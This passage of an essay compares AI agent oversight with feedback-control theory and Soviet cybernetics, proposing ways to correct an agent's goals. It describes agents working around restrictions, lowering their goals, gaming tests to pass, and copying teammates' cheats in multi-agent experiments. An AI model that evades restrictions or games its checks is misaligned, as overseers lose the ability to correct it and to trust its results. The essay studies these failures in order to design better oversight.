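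A good feedback controller cancels disturbances, whether they come from the weather or from a person trying to interfere. Similarly, an agent may treat a locked door, an error message or a "no" from a stranger as an obstacle to its goal. A more capable agent will be better at getting around these obstacles. Blocking its route may just lead it to find another, so people who want to correct it need a way to change its goal, as a higher loop does to a lower one in Powers's hierarchy.

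This suggests a simple experiment in which one group of agents receives a restriction as a tool error and another receives it as a message from the person who set the task. If the second group stops more often, the channel matters, and developers could deliver important refusals that way. If both groups look for a way around the restriction, the loop explanation would still fit, but the agents would lack the kind of channel Powers described.

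Leaving a goal open to change is dangerous because anyone who can reach the channel for changing it can misuse it. The goal can also drift without outside interference. Suppose an agent has a target of 10,000 tractors and lowers it by 1 per cent after each setback because the old figure now seems unrealistic. After 50 setbacks the target is 10,000 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6,050, though no single cut looks like giving up. An agent that cannot fix a program and decides that passing the tests will have to do has also lowered its goal, but in one step. Some reward hacking may therefore happen because the agent reopened its goal and settled on an easier one by itself.

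Glushkov's method lets managers reopen the question but allows only the planners to answer it. For an AI agent, this means stopping to ask, with the original goal on record so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. But the questions can become too many to review properly. If a task has 200 steps and 5 per cent of them fail, the agent has 10 questions per task, and a company running 1,000 such tasks a day needs people to answer 10,000 questions a day. They will soon start approving things without reading them. Glushkov's planners avoided this by hearing only about misses that nobody lower down could remove, and an agent could likewise try the permitted alternatives first. To do that, it must know which alternatives are permitted, which the agents in the Anthropic cases got wrong.

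Groups of agents add another difficulty, because agents can learn methods of cheating from a record of failures. In Vaid's experiments, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, though such agents rarely cheated alone. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. On new problems, with no cheat to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

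Tsetlin's voters could not have learned the habit from each other, because they never saw each other's votes. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Hiding a rejected method from other agents and telling them only that something failed might therefore work better than labelling the method. But it would also stop agents from learning from each other's honest mistakes.

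### Dogs, planners and trained networks

All this advice is based on systems that differ from AI models in important ways. Natural selection shaped animals' needs according to whether they helped the animals survive, and survival is very hard to fake. An animal's signals can still mislead it. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet to a rat but provides no energy. However, the rat's blood sugar doesn't rise, and it gets hungry again. A model that fools its test during training gets the full reward, and nothing corrects it later unless its developers have built a check that does what hunger does for the rat.

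Soviet planners had authority over their computers. Displan did not carry out its own plans, had nothing to gain from the planners' answers, and was slow enough for people to check. Planners using dialogue control therefore never faced a machine that could steer the conversation or continue after they refused. The method's safeguards protected people from each other, but did not always do so very well.

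Engineers also knew where to find the reference value in a thermostat, and Powers proposed a place for it in an animal. No one has identified one in a trained network. The advice to correct a system through its reference value applies only if the system has one that people can change. Experiments on editing networks have not yet shown this for any system that resembles a commercial assistant.

Alignment researchers read Wiener, and Russell has often quoted his 1960 warning. They do not seem to have read the Soviet authors, since no work on alignment appears to cite Anokhin, Bernstein, Glushkov or Dmitry Pospelov. The lessons drawn from those four are therefore untested analogies. Engineers arrived at some of the same precautions by other routes, such as using several independent checks or asking when in doubt, and the evidence for these comes from their own work, not from Soviet experiments.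 The Soviet theories might still add something that AI researchers have not tried. The best candidate is probably Glushkov's rule about who may lower a goal and when, because it is specific enough to build into an agent and compare with the alternatives.
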